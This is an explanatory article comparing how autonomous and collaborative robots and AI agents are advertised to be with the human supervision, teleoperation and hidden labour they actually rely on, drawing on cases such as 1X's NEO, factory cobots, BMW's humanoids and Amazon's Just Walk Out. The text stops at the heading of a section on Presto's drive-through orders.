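# Advertised autonomy and the human work behind deployed AI and robots

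## What do autonomy and collaboration mean when a company claims them?

In robotics and AI, autonomy is how much of a task a system decides and carries out without human input under stated conditions. Companies use the word, and related terms such as "self-driving" and "agentic", to sell household robots, cars and business software. They sell other machines as "collaborative", promising that a person and a machine will work on something together. Many of these products depend on people who watch them, steer them remotely, keep other people out of their way or lay out their steps in advance. How much of this work a product needs, compared with what its advertising suggests, matters to buyers who need to know when to pay attention and to anyone who takes deployed products as evidence of what AI can do unaided.

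On October 28, 2025, the robotics company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), includes the heading "NEO Operates Autonomously and Learns New Skills Over Time". Owners could leave a list of chores, such as folding laundry, and come back to a cleaner home. For chores NEO had not yet learned, they could book a "1X Expert" to guide it. Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported more bluntly that a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset gets remote access to the robot's body and cameras. NEO had performed no task autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

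1X disclosed the Expert's involvement but not how much of the housework the Expert would do. The launch announcement presents laundry as something NEO does, but the order page, 1X's *NEO*, uses it as the example of a complex task for which an Expert "can remotely supervise" the robot. "Supervise" understates the Expert's role if the person in the headset is moving the robot's arms. In August 2026, with deliveries planned by December, the technology news site OODAloop reported that 1X had still not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

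### Two promises

Engineers and scientists use "autonomous" in nearly opposite ways. In industrial automation, high autonomy implies that an operator can specify what the robot will do, whereas in biology and cognitive science, an agent is autonomous only if an operator cannot fully control it. *Foundation for a classification of collaboration levels for human-robot cooperation in manufacturing* (2019) records both usages.

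*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designs it to operate without involvement from the user, meaning whoever made the initial request. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions over several steps. The definition works well for software with one person at the keyboard, but it would rate NEO as highly autonomous even while a 1X employee operates the robot to fold shirts, because the owner who asked for the laundry and left the house has no further involvement. Comparing claims with practice therefore requires counting input from any person, not just the customer.

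Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is the range of things it can do. They describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. This agent is highly autonomous but has little agency.

The historian of technology David Mindell has raised a more basic objection, which the 2019 classification paper recounts. He argues that full autonomy is a myth because a machine still contains its designer's assumptions and plans, and anyone who works with a robot is in effect cooperating with its programmer. This is true, but it doesn't help readers check an advertisement. If design counts as human input, neither a thermostat nor a driverless taxi is autonomous, and the word no longer distinguishes between them. It is more useful to count what people contribute during the task and to describe separately what they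 built in beforehand.

Collaboration has to be measured separately from autonomy. Its measure is interaction depth, which is how closely a person and a machine adjust to each other on a shared task, from working apart to acting jointly moment by moment. Interaction depth can be low when autonomy is high. A claim of autonomy is false when people do more of the work than the company said, while a claim of collaboration is false when people and the machine work together less closely than it said. A welding robot that runs all shift inside a locked cage, with no one touching it, supports a claim of autonomy but refutes a claim of collaboration. Anyone checking a product therefore has to establish which claim they are testing before they can judge the evidence.

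### Three scales

Graduated scales of automation go back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 drew up ten levels for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The levels run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything and determining what information the person receives. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the development from this scale to the levels now used for cars and AI agents.

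**Driving.** The best-known descendant is J3016, the standard of the engineering association SAE International. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels according to who does what. An equivalent text issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, spells out the parts:

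- The *driving task* is everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers and signaling. Choosing the destination is not part of it.
- The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its conditions. Someone or something must either take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a stable stop.
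- The *operating conditions*, formally the operational design domain, are the circumstances a feature is built for, such as dense traffic on a freeway or a mapped city center.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, with warnings or momentary help | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
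| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | All |

The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide, says that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3 the system asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do. At Level 4 no one has to be ready to take over while the car is within its stated conditions. A car that can pull over by itself in some emergencies but not in others remains at Level 3. The engineers' joint text also lists "autonomous" and "self-driving", the words that appear most often in advertising, as deprecated terms.

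Scales for factories measure how deeply people and robots interact. In *coexistence*, a person and a robot work near each other on separate tasks. In *cooperation*, they share a goal but complete their parts independently, like students who divide an essay into sections and paste them together. In *collaboration*, each adapts to the other throughout, like two people who tilt a table together to carry it through a doorway. Both comparisons come from *Foundation for a classification of collaboration levels for human-robot cooperation in manufacturing*, which treats the three levels as increasingly demanding. Full collaboration requires shared attention and shared intentions, and each side must be ready to respond to what the other is doing.

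The industrial definition of collaboration requires much less. ISO defines collaborative operation as a state in which a specially designed robot system and an operator work within a shared workspace, where both can perform tasks at the same time. The definition does not require them to work on the same object or adjust to each other. A manufacturer of cobots, the robots sold as co-workers, can therefore call a machine collaborative in the ISO sense when a cognitive scientist would call the arrangement coexistence.

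**Agents.** Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with one example agent and one request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model, tools and working environment are the same at every level.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does | How the user can step in |
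|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Helps when called on; suggests searches or code | Plans and directs the work | Full control at all times |
| 2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and does the rest | Can take over the agent's work at any point |
| 3, consultant | Plans and carries out the work, pausing for advice | Gives preferences and feedback | Can pause it or request changes |
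| 4, approver | Works alone until it is blocked or reaches a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses | Mainly when the agent requests it |
| 5, observer | Does everything, including working around obstacles | Reads the activity log | Emergency off-switch only |

The example agent is equally capable in every row of the table, which supports the paper's main argument that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a very capable model get approval for each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. Product names are a poor guide to the level of autonomy. For example, Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, where the user is a collaborator.

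### Why one number misleads

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. At Level 3 in the table above, the agent leads and the user is a consultant. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces that scale beside one by Meredith Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is a co-equal "collaborator" at Level 3 and a "consultant" at Level 2. On a third scale, from *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), Level 3 means full autonomy in some conditions, with a possible request for a human takeover. A vendor that advertises a "Level 3 agent" without naming the scale therefore tells buyers very little about how autonomous the agent is.

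Even on a single scale, a level can describe what designers intended, what a system achieved in a test, or what happens in use. The driving levels describe intent. SAE International defines each role by the design of the system and "not necessarily" by what anyone does, so a driver who neglects the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. Under J3016, the manufacturer determines the level of its own system. A Level 2 label therefore assigns duties but doesn't measure how well the car drives or how attentive its drivers are.

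A test answers a different question. Feng and colleagues propose what they call an assisted evaluation, in which a helper stands by while the agent attempts a set of tasks:

1. The evaluators choose a success threshold and run the agent with no help. If it reaches the threshold, it rates as Level 5.
2. If it falls short, the helper begins to give approvals and refusals, as a Level 4 user would, and the agent tries again.
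3. The helper becomes more involved with each round until the agent reaches the threshold. The help it needed at that point determines its level.

This procedure would measure the minimum human involvement a product needs to work, which most advertisements omit. But it fits poorly with the paper's definition of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Under that definition, putting a better model in an unchanged design should not change the autonomy level, but in this procedure it could, because the agent would pass with less help. Easier tasks or a lower threshold would have the same effect. The result is best read as applying only to the agent, tasks and threshold tested.

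A product's autonomy in use can differ from the level it was designed for and the level it showed in tests. An approver who clicks "yes" to every request is effectively an observer, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of Level 4. Cautious users may instead check every step of an agent that could work unsupervised. A product may therefore do less without supervision than its maker says, or less than it is able to do.

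Driving automation levels apply to whichever feature is engaged, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 while it parks itself. A household robot's autonomy also varies by task. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, rents out humanoid cleaners and is open about how they work. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said in 2026 that a person operates each robot from a central location with AI assisting, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. That November, its cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. To make a bed or fold laundry, a pilot performs the motions and sensors transmit them to the robot, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). Both statements may be accurate, since Weinzierl's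 is about what the robot can do and Koch's is about how the company runs the service. An average of the two would misdescribe both mopping and bed-making.

A single scale from person alone to machine alone also leaves out interaction depth. It makes everything in between look like unfinished automation, though in a factory the middle may be the goal, with the person and the machine each doing what they do best.

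### Autonowashing and agent washing

Liza Dixon, a researcher in human-machine interaction, named overstated automation in *Autonowashing* (2020). The term, modeled on "greenwashing", describes "the gap in the presentation of automation and the actual system capabilities". Dixon was concerned with car safety. Marketing and media descriptions shape what drivers believe a system can do, and drivers who overestimate it stop paying attention.

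One of Dixon's examples is a 2016 Mercedes-Benz campaign that presented the new E-Class as able to drive itself. TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in ‘self-driving’ cars* (2020) reports that consumers complained, the US Federal Trade Commission became involved, and Mercedes withdrew the advertisements after first contesting the complaints. The article also covers Tesla's product names, the most familiar case. Dixon did not think the SAE levels would clear up the confusion by themselves, since they were written for engineers and few buyers will study them.

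"Agent washing" is the later counterpart for software, and the term dates back to at least June 2025. In a press release that month, the research firm Gartner (2025) defined it as rebranding existing products, such as AI assistants, chatbots and scripted office automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". ITPro, a trade publication, credited Gartner with the term. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real". That figure has been widely repeated, but Gartner gave no criteria for a real vendor in the release and did not explain how it arrived at the number, so the figure is an analyst's judgment about the mid-2025 market rather than a survey result.

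Autonowashing leads buyers to think a partly automated car automates more than it does. Agent washing, in Gartner's original sense, means relabeling an ordinary chatbot or script as an agent. The term has since broadened to include overstated autonomy. *Agent Washing* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, applies it to inflated claims about an agent's autonomy, functions or business results. It adds that a company that does deploy agents may create as much legal risk by disclosing too little about them. By May 2026 Gartner (2026) was warning of agent washing in supply chain planning software.

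### How to describe a deployment

A fuller description than a level starts from the people. Their involvement takes four main forms, and most deployed systems combine several.

- *Supervision*: a person watches the system or approves its actions, with the power to stop or correct it.
- *Segregation*: the operator of the system keeps people and machine apart, in space or in time, so that they do not interact while it works.
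- *Scaffolding*: people build fixed workflows, prompts, tools and permissions around a model to steer and limit it. In a robot, maps and speed limits do the same job.
- *Hidden labour*: people do part of the work out of the customer's sight, while the product passes for automatic.

An invented example about delivery robots shows how these ideas fit together. Delivery is a realistic case because robots that navigate are further along than robots that handle objects. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that robots already deliver food commercially in multiple cities, while most household and industrial tasks are not at that stage. Suppose a company runs ten sidewalk robots and advertises them as "autonomous couriers that work alongside restaurant staff". In one week, the robots make 100 trips and cover 200 kilometers.

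Supervision comes from one employee in a control room, who watches all ten robots and can stop any of them. Segregation means that the robots stay out of kitchens and off the streets around a school at closing time, and that staff load them only at a marked bay with the wheels locked. Engineers built the scaffolding earlier, when they mapped every sidewalk, chose the permitted crossings and wrote a rule that a robot blocked for 30 seconds must stop and call for help. The hidden labour is the work of answering those calls. During the week, remote workers gave advice 33 times while the robot's software kept control of its motion (remote assistance), and took the controls 12 times, for about 100 meters each (remote operation). The 45 interventions occurred on 30 of the trips.

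The company could truthfully publish several figures from this one week. Software controlled the robots' motion for 99.4 percent of the distance, since people drove only 1.2 of the 200 kilometers. Seventy percent of trips needed no help. People stepped in once every 4.4 kilometers, and someone watched every trip. An advertisement would probably lead with the 99.4 percent. A city deciding whether one employee can safely watch ten robots would learn more from how often people stepped in, how many trips were watched, and how long each robot waited for an answer.

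Restaurant staff put a bag in the box and walk away, and the robot carries it to the customer. This is cooperation, because each does its own part toward the same delivery and neither adjusts to the other. The robot merely coexists with pedestrians. A single user role cannot cover both the customer and the employee in the control room. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the customer following a dot on a map is an observer, while the employee may be an observer one minute and an operator the next.

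An accurate description of the service therefore takes a few sentences. On mapped sidewalks and at set hours, software does nearly all the driving. One person watches ten robots. Remote workers help on three trips in ten and sometimes drive, and restaurant staff load the box. The robots may not have needed all that help, since workers may have stepped in too soon in some of the 45 interventions. The 70 trips without help don't show that the robots could run unwatched, because the robots may have met few surprises that week. To find out how much help the robots need, the company would have to test them without it, somewhere a failure could do no harm.

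## Do robots sold as co-workers work together with people?

Robots sold as co-workers mostly work near people rather than with them. Workers load the robot, press start and step in when something jams. Interviews and surveys since 2020 have repeatedly found this pattern, and the robot makers' trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), describes it too. These robots, called cobots, are arms with built-in limits on force and speed that often let a factory run them without a cage. The IFR's *How robots work alongside humans* reports that cobots made up 10.5 percent of the 541,302 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023, or about 57,000 machines.

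### What "collaborative" promises

The National Robotics Initiative 2.0, a US research funding program, defined the ideal "co-robot" as "an adaptable partner" that improves a team's performance even when its role, its teammates or the team's goal changes. In *Working with Bounded Collaboration*, Cheon, Schneiders and Skov (2022) compared such definitions with how companies sell and use cobots. They analyzed 115 customer stories published by two manufacturers, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots, interviewed 14 people at four companies and visited two Danish factories.

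In the customer stories, "collaboration" refers to very different arrangements. One worker said colleagues could run the robots easily, "like on/off", and concluded, "So it's collaboration." A 3D-printing company liked that it could run its robot around the clock "without any human oversight". One managing director stressed cooperation from the start to calm employees who might fear the robots.

People who worked for cobot manufacturers were more guarded in interviews. A country manager called collaboration "very theoretical" and said most people in the market understand a cobot as "a robot without fencing". A colleague in technical support said that "collaborative robot" usually means a robot with limited power and force, and that the term has no strict definition.

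### What researchers found in factories

Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?*, interviewed nine manufacturing experts about how companies use cobots. The experts described mostly low-level interaction, such as pressing start and stop buttons. They said companies seldom moved cobots from job to job, although flexibility is one of the robots' main selling points. They also thought that anything more collaborative would take traditional robotics skills, which cobots were supposed to make unnecessary. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common each kind of use is, but later work suggests the same pattern.

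Cheon and colleagues observed a welder they call Margot at a Danish company with fewer than 50 employees that bends metal profiles into rings. Before the cobot came, Margot laid four pieces on a round table, clamped them, welded them at regular intervals and turned the table by hand after each weld. Margot still lays out and clamps the pieces, but then walks behind a welding curtain, checks the settings on a tablet about three meters from the robot and presses start. Margot waits 60 to 90 seconds while the robot welds, then comes back to unload the ring.

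Margot and the robot cooperate on the same ring but never work on it at the same time. An engineer at a much larger Danish company told the researchers that most of its cobot installations had turned out to be "a robot standing alone and handling parts", a job an ordinary industrial robot could have done.

Cheon and colleagues call this *bounded collaboration*, meaning that the collaboration people expected happens only in part. It may be limited to side tasks such as clearing a fault, or to the moments when a person can safely come close. Their evidence has clear biases. The customer stories are marketing, a manufacturer helped arrange some of the access, and only two of the 14 interviewees were production workers. But manufacturers have good reason to publish their best examples of people and robots working together, so the scarcity of such examples in the customer stories supports the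 finding.

Salunkhe, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Hype Cycle of Collaborative Robot Applications*, surveyed 78 production engineers and managers from 15 organizations in Sweden and Denmark. Only 19 had put a cobot application into use. The researchers asked all respondents which type of collaboration suited their own application, from a caged robot to a person and robot working on the same component at once. The published percentages work out as follows.

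| Type that suits the application | Already using cobots (19) | Not yet using them (59) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a cage | 2 | 8 |
| Side by side, no cage, separate workspaces | 9 | 17 |
| Shared workspace, one works at a time | 6 | 9 |
| Shared workspace, separate tasks at the same time | 2 | 12 |
| Same component at the same time | 0 | 13 |

More than a fifth of the people who were still planning to use a cobot wanted the deepest form of collaboration, but nobody who already had a cobot wanted it. Experience may have lowered expectations, or companies with simpler needs may have been the first to buy. The sample is too small to decide between these explanations, and the researchers recruited participants from visitors to demonstrations at a robotics lab.

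More recently, Callari, Curzi and Lohse (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Realising human-robot collaboration in manufacturing?*, for which they interviewed 39 people across Europe in 2024, including robot makers, manufacturers, researchers and union representatives, and visited a car plant. They write, "Human-robot collaboration in manufacturing is still a vision." Based on earlier research rather than a count from their interviews, they see emerging examples in surgery but few in factories, and say most manufacturing trials of close collaboration have stayed in the laboratory. They do recognize a middle ground in current manufacturing, where a robot and a worker do different tasks in the same process. For instance, the robot may supply the right tool when the worker needs it.

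The International Federation of Robotics' *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) reports that in the most common applications, robots and employees share a workspace and complete their tasks one after the other. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, also reports that a large share of cobots do not truly collaborate with people, but it takes this from the federation, so it isn't independent confirmation. The federation's statements still carry weight because its members sell these robots and would gain from a more flattering account.

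In 2017, Automation World's *The Realities of the Human-Machine Relationship* reported that 98 percent of industrial robot use still took place behind a cage or other hard guard. The journalist had heard this at a trade show, where Sebastien Schmitt, a manager at the robot maker Stäubli, was presenting five stages of human-robot collaboration. The figure is best treated as one manager's statement, since the article cites no survey and Stäubli was promoting a robot that it said could work at all five stages. It is also limited evidence about cobots because it covers every kind of industrial robot, including the many that nobody advertised as co-workers.

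### Why robots still need distance

A moving robot arm can injure someone, and the accepted ways of preventing this all restrict how the robot moves or how close people can get. EU-OSHA describes four:

- *Monitored standstill*: the robot stops when a person enters its space and stays still until the person leaves.
- *Hand guiding*: the robot moves only while a person steers it.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: both can move at once, but the robot stops if the distance between them becomes too small.
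- *Power and force limiting*: the two may touch, because the robot's design keeps the force and pressure of a collision below set limits.

Only power and force limiting lets a person work within reach of a robot that is moving on its own, and it makes the robot slow and weak. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the permitted speed depends on how much force a part of the body can take, how springy that part is, and the moving masses on both sides. The energy of a collision grows with mass and with the square of speed. If the body part is much heavier than the robot's moving parts, a robot with four times the moving mass may go only half as fast, so carrying a heavy load also lowers the permitted speed. Limiting force doesn't help much if the robot is holding something sharp, and Callari and colleagues point out that an unsafe tool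 makes the whole robot unsafe.

A faster robot has to keep its distance. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, provides a formula for how much. The *protective separation distance* is the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before it reaches the person:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 meters per second, the specification's default walking speed, while the robot moves toward the person at 1 meter per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. The calculation uses the version of the formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, which assumes the robot's average speed while braking is half its initial speed.

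| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot moves while braking | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 m |
| $C$ | Allowance for how far a person can reach in | 0.2 m for all three allowances |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty about the person's position | Included above |
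| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Included above |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 1.3 m |

At 1.3 meters, the person is well out of arm's reach and cannot hold a part steady while the robot works on it. Most of the distance comes from the person's own walking, so the robot's stopping time matters more than how far it travels while stopping. If the robot moved at 2 meters per second with the same brakes, it would take 0.8 seconds to stop and the distance would double to about 2.6 meters. At 0.25 meters per second, the distance would shrink to about 0.6 meters, but the robot would work very slowly. The example is close to real equipment: *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, which gave 0.85 meters for the person's movement alone.

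Some factories let their robots run fast only when nobody is near, so the robots get the most done when no one is working with them. One company in Cheon and colleagues' collection put its cobots behind lightweight plexiglass guards and light curtains. When a worker opens a door or reaches in, the robots slow to what the company calls "collaborative speed", and they return to full speed when the worker leaves. Another company painted yellow and black stripes on the floor, and scanners slow the robot when an employee crosses them.

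When the fence around a robot is removed, sensors often still keep the robot and people apart. For *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA surveyed and interviewed 203 industry experts across Europe in winter 2024. More than 40 percent of participants reported using laser scanners, light curtains and limits on where a robot's joints can go. Fewer than 5 percent mentioned robot skin, which senses touch, or ultrasonic sensors. Among participants with experience of risk assessment, 53 percent considered current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences.

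The loss of speed also disappoints buyers. In Salunkhe and colleagues' survey, 53 percent of respondents who already used cobots said the applications fell short on requirements such as speed, reach or acceptance by operators. Only 3 percent of respondents without cobots expected such shortfalls.

### The safety standard drops the term

Under the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, only an application (the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings) can be collaborative. The second part of the standard states that "the term 'collaborative robot' is not used in this document", as quoted in Packaging News' *What's in a name?*. The revision also drops "collaborative operation", the older term for sharing a workspace. It absorbed the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard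 receives major overhaul* (2025).

Rosanne Jessop, who runs the safety company Pilz in Australia and New Zealand, told Packaging News that "a collaborative robot does not exist". A company can put the same machine in a fenced cell or an open space. The US version of the robot safety standard also applies the word "collaborative" to how a robot is used rather than to the robot itself, according to Manufacturing Dive. Buyers therefore can't assume that a robot sold as collaborative is safe to work beside. They need a risk assessment of the particular installation and a record of how people and the robot will interact.

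The new wording applies the label "collaborative" to the installation instead of the product, but it requires no deeper interaction than the old wording did. EU-OSHA explains that an application is collaborative under this definition if the operator and the robot are in the same safeguarded space for at least part of the robot's sequence. An installation can meet that definition and still fall far short of the "adaptable partner" envisioned in the US research program.

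The term "collaborative robot" is still used outside the standard. *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry* (Haghighi, Cheraghi et al., 2025), which covers 532 papers, still defines a cobot as a robot inherently designed to interact physically with people or share their space. Manufacturers also still sell robots as cobots. A buyer who sees the term in a brochure should treat it as marketing and ask what the installation will look like.

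### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Companies are again promising robot co-workers, this time humanoids that are much heavier than earlier machines. Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 on September 15, 2026. It is 1.80 meters tall, weighs 129 kilograms and is meant to move loads alongside employees in warehouses and factories, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit 5* (2026). The "20 heures d'autonomie" in the French headline refers to battery life, not unsupervised work. "Alongside" could mean that the robot only coexists with the staff, carrying boxes in its own aisle, or that it collaborates with them, for example by lifting the other end of a worker's box.

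At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 03, a humanoid from the US company Figure, sorts incoming components and places them in carts in the order the assembly line needs. Automated vehicles then take the carts to the line, as Сергеев (2026) reports in *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов* for the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The people assembling cars depend on the robot's work, but in this arrangement they cooperate with it at a distance, through the carts and the vehicles that deliver them.

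The press has nevertheless described the robot as a colleague, as in the Carscoops headline *BMW's Newest American Worker Is A Robot That Looks Eerily Human* (2026). Сергеев reports that journalists who saw the robot thought it looked more like a workmate than a trade-show prototype. This is a judgment about appearance. Few people would call a wheeled arm that sorted the same parts into the same carts a workmate, though it would interact with the staff just as much.

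These deployments are also at an early stage. In June 2026, eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) described BMW as expanding its humanoid testing at Spartanburg and at Leipzig in Germany. King (2026), in *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots*, reported on a pilot with a robot that can take different tools on its hands and help produce batteries and vehicle components. That headline is about replacing workers rather than working with them. In August, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported that humans were still faster than the new factory robots.

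Companies have a strong safety reason to keep humanoids away from people. Fraunhofer IPA asked 97 of its participants whether their facility could use humanoids safely. Fifty-four percent saw additional safety challenges, 33 percent were unsure how to do it, and 13 percent expected no extra difficulty. Those answers predate the 2026 deployments, but the physical problem remains. The separation formula assumes that a robot can stop and stay still. A robot arm bolted to the floor can, but a two-legged robot must keep its balance and may fall if it loses power. Force limits are also harder to meet when the whole body of a 129-kilogram machine is moving.

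Whether a particular humanoid works with people depends partly on whether it carries on, slows down or stops when someone walks up to it, and on who else is there. An employee assigned to restart the robot or pick up what it drops is part of the system, even if the advertisement shows the robot alone. Product launches and videos rarely make either fact clear, but a visitor to the factory could learn both in a few minutes.

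### When a robot is better left alone

Shallow interaction isn't necessarily a failure. If a robot can do a job by itself, having a person adjust to it moment by moment may add only risk and delay. Margot's employer has good reason to keep people away from the welding, which produces toxic fumes. A coworker of Margot's called distance from the smoke one of the cobot's great advantages. A project manager at the company said a 63-year-old employee had decided to work two more years because of the robot.

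Cobots can also raise output when they work alone. Pietrykowski and Folster (2019), in *Boundary Crossings*, describe a Michigan car-parts supplier with fewer than 100 employees that installed 12 cobots over four years. Output on its large projects rose from roughly 1,600 to 3,400 parts a day. Part of the gain came from a third shift that ran "lights-out", with no workers on the floor. Folster works for a distributor that sells Universal Robots' machines, so the case was chosen by someone with an interest in it.

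A robot without a cage can be useful even if it works alone. An engineer told Cheon and colleagues that an operator can reach a cobot, fix a fault and leave in 20 seconds, compared with two minutes for a robot inside a safety zone. Cobots are also easier to program and move, according to the IFR, which helps small companies that make many products in small batches. But the IFR also notes that a traditional robot can be an alternative where people and robots don't interact directly, and it can be faster and carry more. A company that never needs anyone near the robot may have accepted a cobot's lower speed without getting any benefit from it.

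People don't always choose closer interaction when they can design the work themselves. Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025), in *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, had 40 students assemble keyboards by hand and then with a cobot, in one of three setups that gave them different amounts of control. Most students changed the robot's speed or the division of tasks. The arrangements they chose often raised productivity and made the work more motivating, but frequently involved little interaction with the robot. These arrangements also tended to make production less reliable and create more psychological safety risks. The result is a reason not to assume that operators want more interaction, although the participants were students in a simulation rather than experienced factory workers.

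Workers bear some of the drawbacks. In EU-OSHA's survey data, cobots are associated with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more time spent working alone, though the robots may not be the cause. Margot's case shows how such a change can happen. The robot took over the welding, the most skilled part of the job, and left Margot the loading and unloading. Many workers in Cheon and colleagues' study liked their new roles and took pride in running the robots, but the researchers still describe Margot as having gone from welder to "cobot supporter".

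## When is a product sold as automatic run by people out of sight?

Some products sold as automatic depend on workers the customer never sees. At a drive-through, for example, a customer speaks to a machine and someone in the Philippines types the order. People run such a product if it would stop working when they did. This is true of workers who type the orders, but not of those who only label old recordings to train the software, since today's orders would still go through without them.

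Hidden labour often works like this:

1. A request reaches the software. A shopper takes a sandwich from a shelf, for instance.
2. The software produces an answer, such as "one sandwich, this shopper", and a score for how confident it is.
3. If the score is above a threshold set by the company, the answer goes straight through. If it is below, a person looks at the case and confirms or corrects the answer.
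4. The customer gets a single receipt, which looks the same either way.

The company's choice of threshold partly determines how automatic the product is. Suppose the software handles 1,000 orders, and 900 score above 0.8 but only 600 score above 0.95. A threshold of 0.8 sends 100 orders to people, and a threshold of 0.95 sends them 400. The software is equally good in both cases, but the lower threshold lets more mistakes through.

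Companies use hidden workers in four ways:

| What the workers do | When they do it | What would happen if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Label data | Afterwards, to train the software | Orders would go through, but the software would improve more slowly |
| Check outputs | Before or after the result goes out, often on a sample | Orders would go through with more undetected mistakes |
| Handle exceptions | When the software is unsure or stuck | Routine orders would go through, and hard ones would fail or come out wrong |
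| Do the task | Every time, or nearly | Almost nothing would go through |

A product is plainly run by people only if its workers do the task themselves. Products whose workers handle exceptions, as remote helpers do for driverless cars, are harder to judge because the exceptions can be one case in a thousand or most cases. The number of workers isn't enough to decide, since a thousand employees could be doing the task or only handling exceptions.

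### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers pick up goods and leave without checking out. Cameras and shelf sensors record who took what, and Amazon charges the shopper afterwards. In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that in mid-2022 over 1,000 workers in India were labeling footage for Amazon and double-checking some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which summarizes that reporting, gives a figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with a target of 20 to 50.

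The story got little attention until April 2024, when Amazon announced it was removing Just Walk Out from its large US grocery stores. Many people then retold it as workers in India watching shoppers live. The Information objected to that version in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024). It also noted that Amazon disputed the exact number of workers but acknowledged that they did the labeling and checked some transactions.

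Amazon replied that its staff label and annotate data and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller account to Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. Kumar said that when the software's confidence falls below a threshold, "maybe somebody should verify it", and that people review a very small percentage of sessions as part of producing the receipt. The two statements are compatible, because reviewing a recording isn't watching live. But someone who read only Amazon's denial could easily conclude that people play no part in producing receipts.

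Kumar said that 700 in 1,000 "sounds high" and was not the rate at which people reviewed receipts. Amazon had labeled a large share of early sessions in its big stores to train the software, and Kumar thought the figure probably combined different kinds of work, which is plausible. One difficult shopping trip could also require several reviews, so 700 reviews per 1,000 sales could mean that people reviewed fewer than 70 percent of sales. Kumar declined to give the share of receipts that people review, which would have settled the matter.

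The public evidence, including Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024), shows that people labeled data, checked outputs and handled exceptions, but not that they did most of the work of charging shoppers. The 700 figure comes from a news report rather than a regulator or a court.

Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh stores, but it reports that Just Walk Out operates in more than 360 locations owned by other companies. On the AWS page that markets the system, one customer calls its shops "autonomous stores". VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon's store closures may signal for unattended retail* reports that the system handled 17.7 million shopping sessions in a year. If Amazon only just met the reported target of 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, and each session were one sale, people would still do 354,000 to 885,000 reviews a year.

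### Presto's drive-through orders

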